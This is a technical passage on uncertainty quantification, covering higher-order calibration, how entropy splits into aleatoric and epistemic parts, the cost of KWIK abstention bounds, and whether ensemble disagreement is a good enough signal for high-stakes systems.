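*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two labels. The model predicts a mixture of probabilities for each input, as an ensemble does. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that get the same mixture, the true probabilities occur in the proportions the mixture gives.

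In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. Either the scans with this prediction are all ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases. If two doctors labelled each scan independently, half the pairs of labels would conflict in the first case and none in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that under higher-order calibration, the mean entropy of the distributions in a predicted mixture equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs that receive that prediction. The mutual information equals the average divergence of those inputs' true probabilities from their mean. This property therefore guarantees the interpretation of the entropy split that researchers usually only assume. Users can also test any existing ensemble for higher-order calibration.

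Two labels per input are enough to measure uncertainty with the Brier score, but not always with entropy. If half the inputs have a true probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. The mean and variance are the same if 32% of inputs have a true probability of 0, 36% have 0.5, and 32% have 1. Pairs of labels can't distinguish these two mixtures, but their average entropies are 0.47 and 0.36 bits. More labels per input solve this problem, although one of the methods needs a number of examples that grows as the number of classes to the power of the number of labels. With ten classes, that factor is 100 for two labels and 100,000 for five.

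Some outcomes happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers, so a second independent outcome doesn't exist. The guarantees are also averages over inputs with the same prediction, and they apply to the distribution that supplied the labels. Pairs of labels therefore reveal what the model is missing about familiar inputs, but not what it would need to know about new ones. Suppose two pharmacists label every red round pill as medicine A and every blue oval pill as medicine B. The model would learn that the second label always matches the first, and it could be just as confident about a red oval pill, which it has never seen.

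### Whether an unproved signal is good enough

A defender of ensembles could call the comparison with KWIK unfair, because nobody can offer a KWIK guarantee for a realistic neural network. Even if only the last layer is treated as a learning problem, with 512 fixed features and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound for noisy linear regression is on the order of $512^3/0.1^4$, or about a trillion abstentions, before constants and logarithmic factors. The true rule would also have to be linear in those features, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that it is often very difficult or impossible to test whether a model class contains the true rule. The exact posterior of a realistic network cannot feasibly be computed either.

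The KWIK standard may also be stricter than most users need. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* calls the ban on mistakes "somewhat extreme in many circumstances". *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* cites efficient algorithms that learn disjunctions when a few mistakes are allowed. Disjunctions are rules that label an input positive if it has at least one of several features. *Online Learning with Abstention* does not assume realizability and instead compares the learner's total loss with that of the best available rule, which may make many mistakes.

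The reply is persuasive where an occasional mistake is acceptable and the inputs stay familiar. A clinic that sorts photographs for a doctor can choose whichever score performs best on its own data, then use a labelled sample to limit the average risk. It needs no theorem about what disagreement means, but it should compare disagreement with softmax confidence, which often worked better in the experiments described earlier.

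The reply is much weaker for the systems Taylor and colleagues had in mind, which would meet unfamiliar situations where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Disagreement can be the best available signal in those situations and still be unreliable. A designer can also restrict the system to inputs like those in the labelled sample, or require a person to approve every consequential action even when all the ensemble members agree.
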